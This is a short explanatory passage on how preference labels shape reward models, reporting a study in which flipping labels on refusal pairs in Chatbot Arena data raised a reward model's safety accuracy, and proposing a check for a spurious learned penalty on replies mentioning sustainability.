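Movva and colleagues found that a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena's votes chose the safe reply in 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would get 25%. They then flipped up to 1,000 labels on pairs in which one reply refused and the other often gave unsafe content, leaving the prompts and replies unchanged. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tasks. The labels on those pairs therefore clearly influence how the reward model treats refusals. Flipping also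 adds examples that favour the safe reply, so deleting the pairs instead would show how much of the original fault came from them.

A feature can shape a model even if it had no influence on the raters. A reward model trained on Community Alignment might learn to give lower scores to any reply that mentions sustainability, even when the user wants to travel with a smaller carbon footprint. A developer could check for this by scoring two versions of a reply to that user, one with train times and one without.
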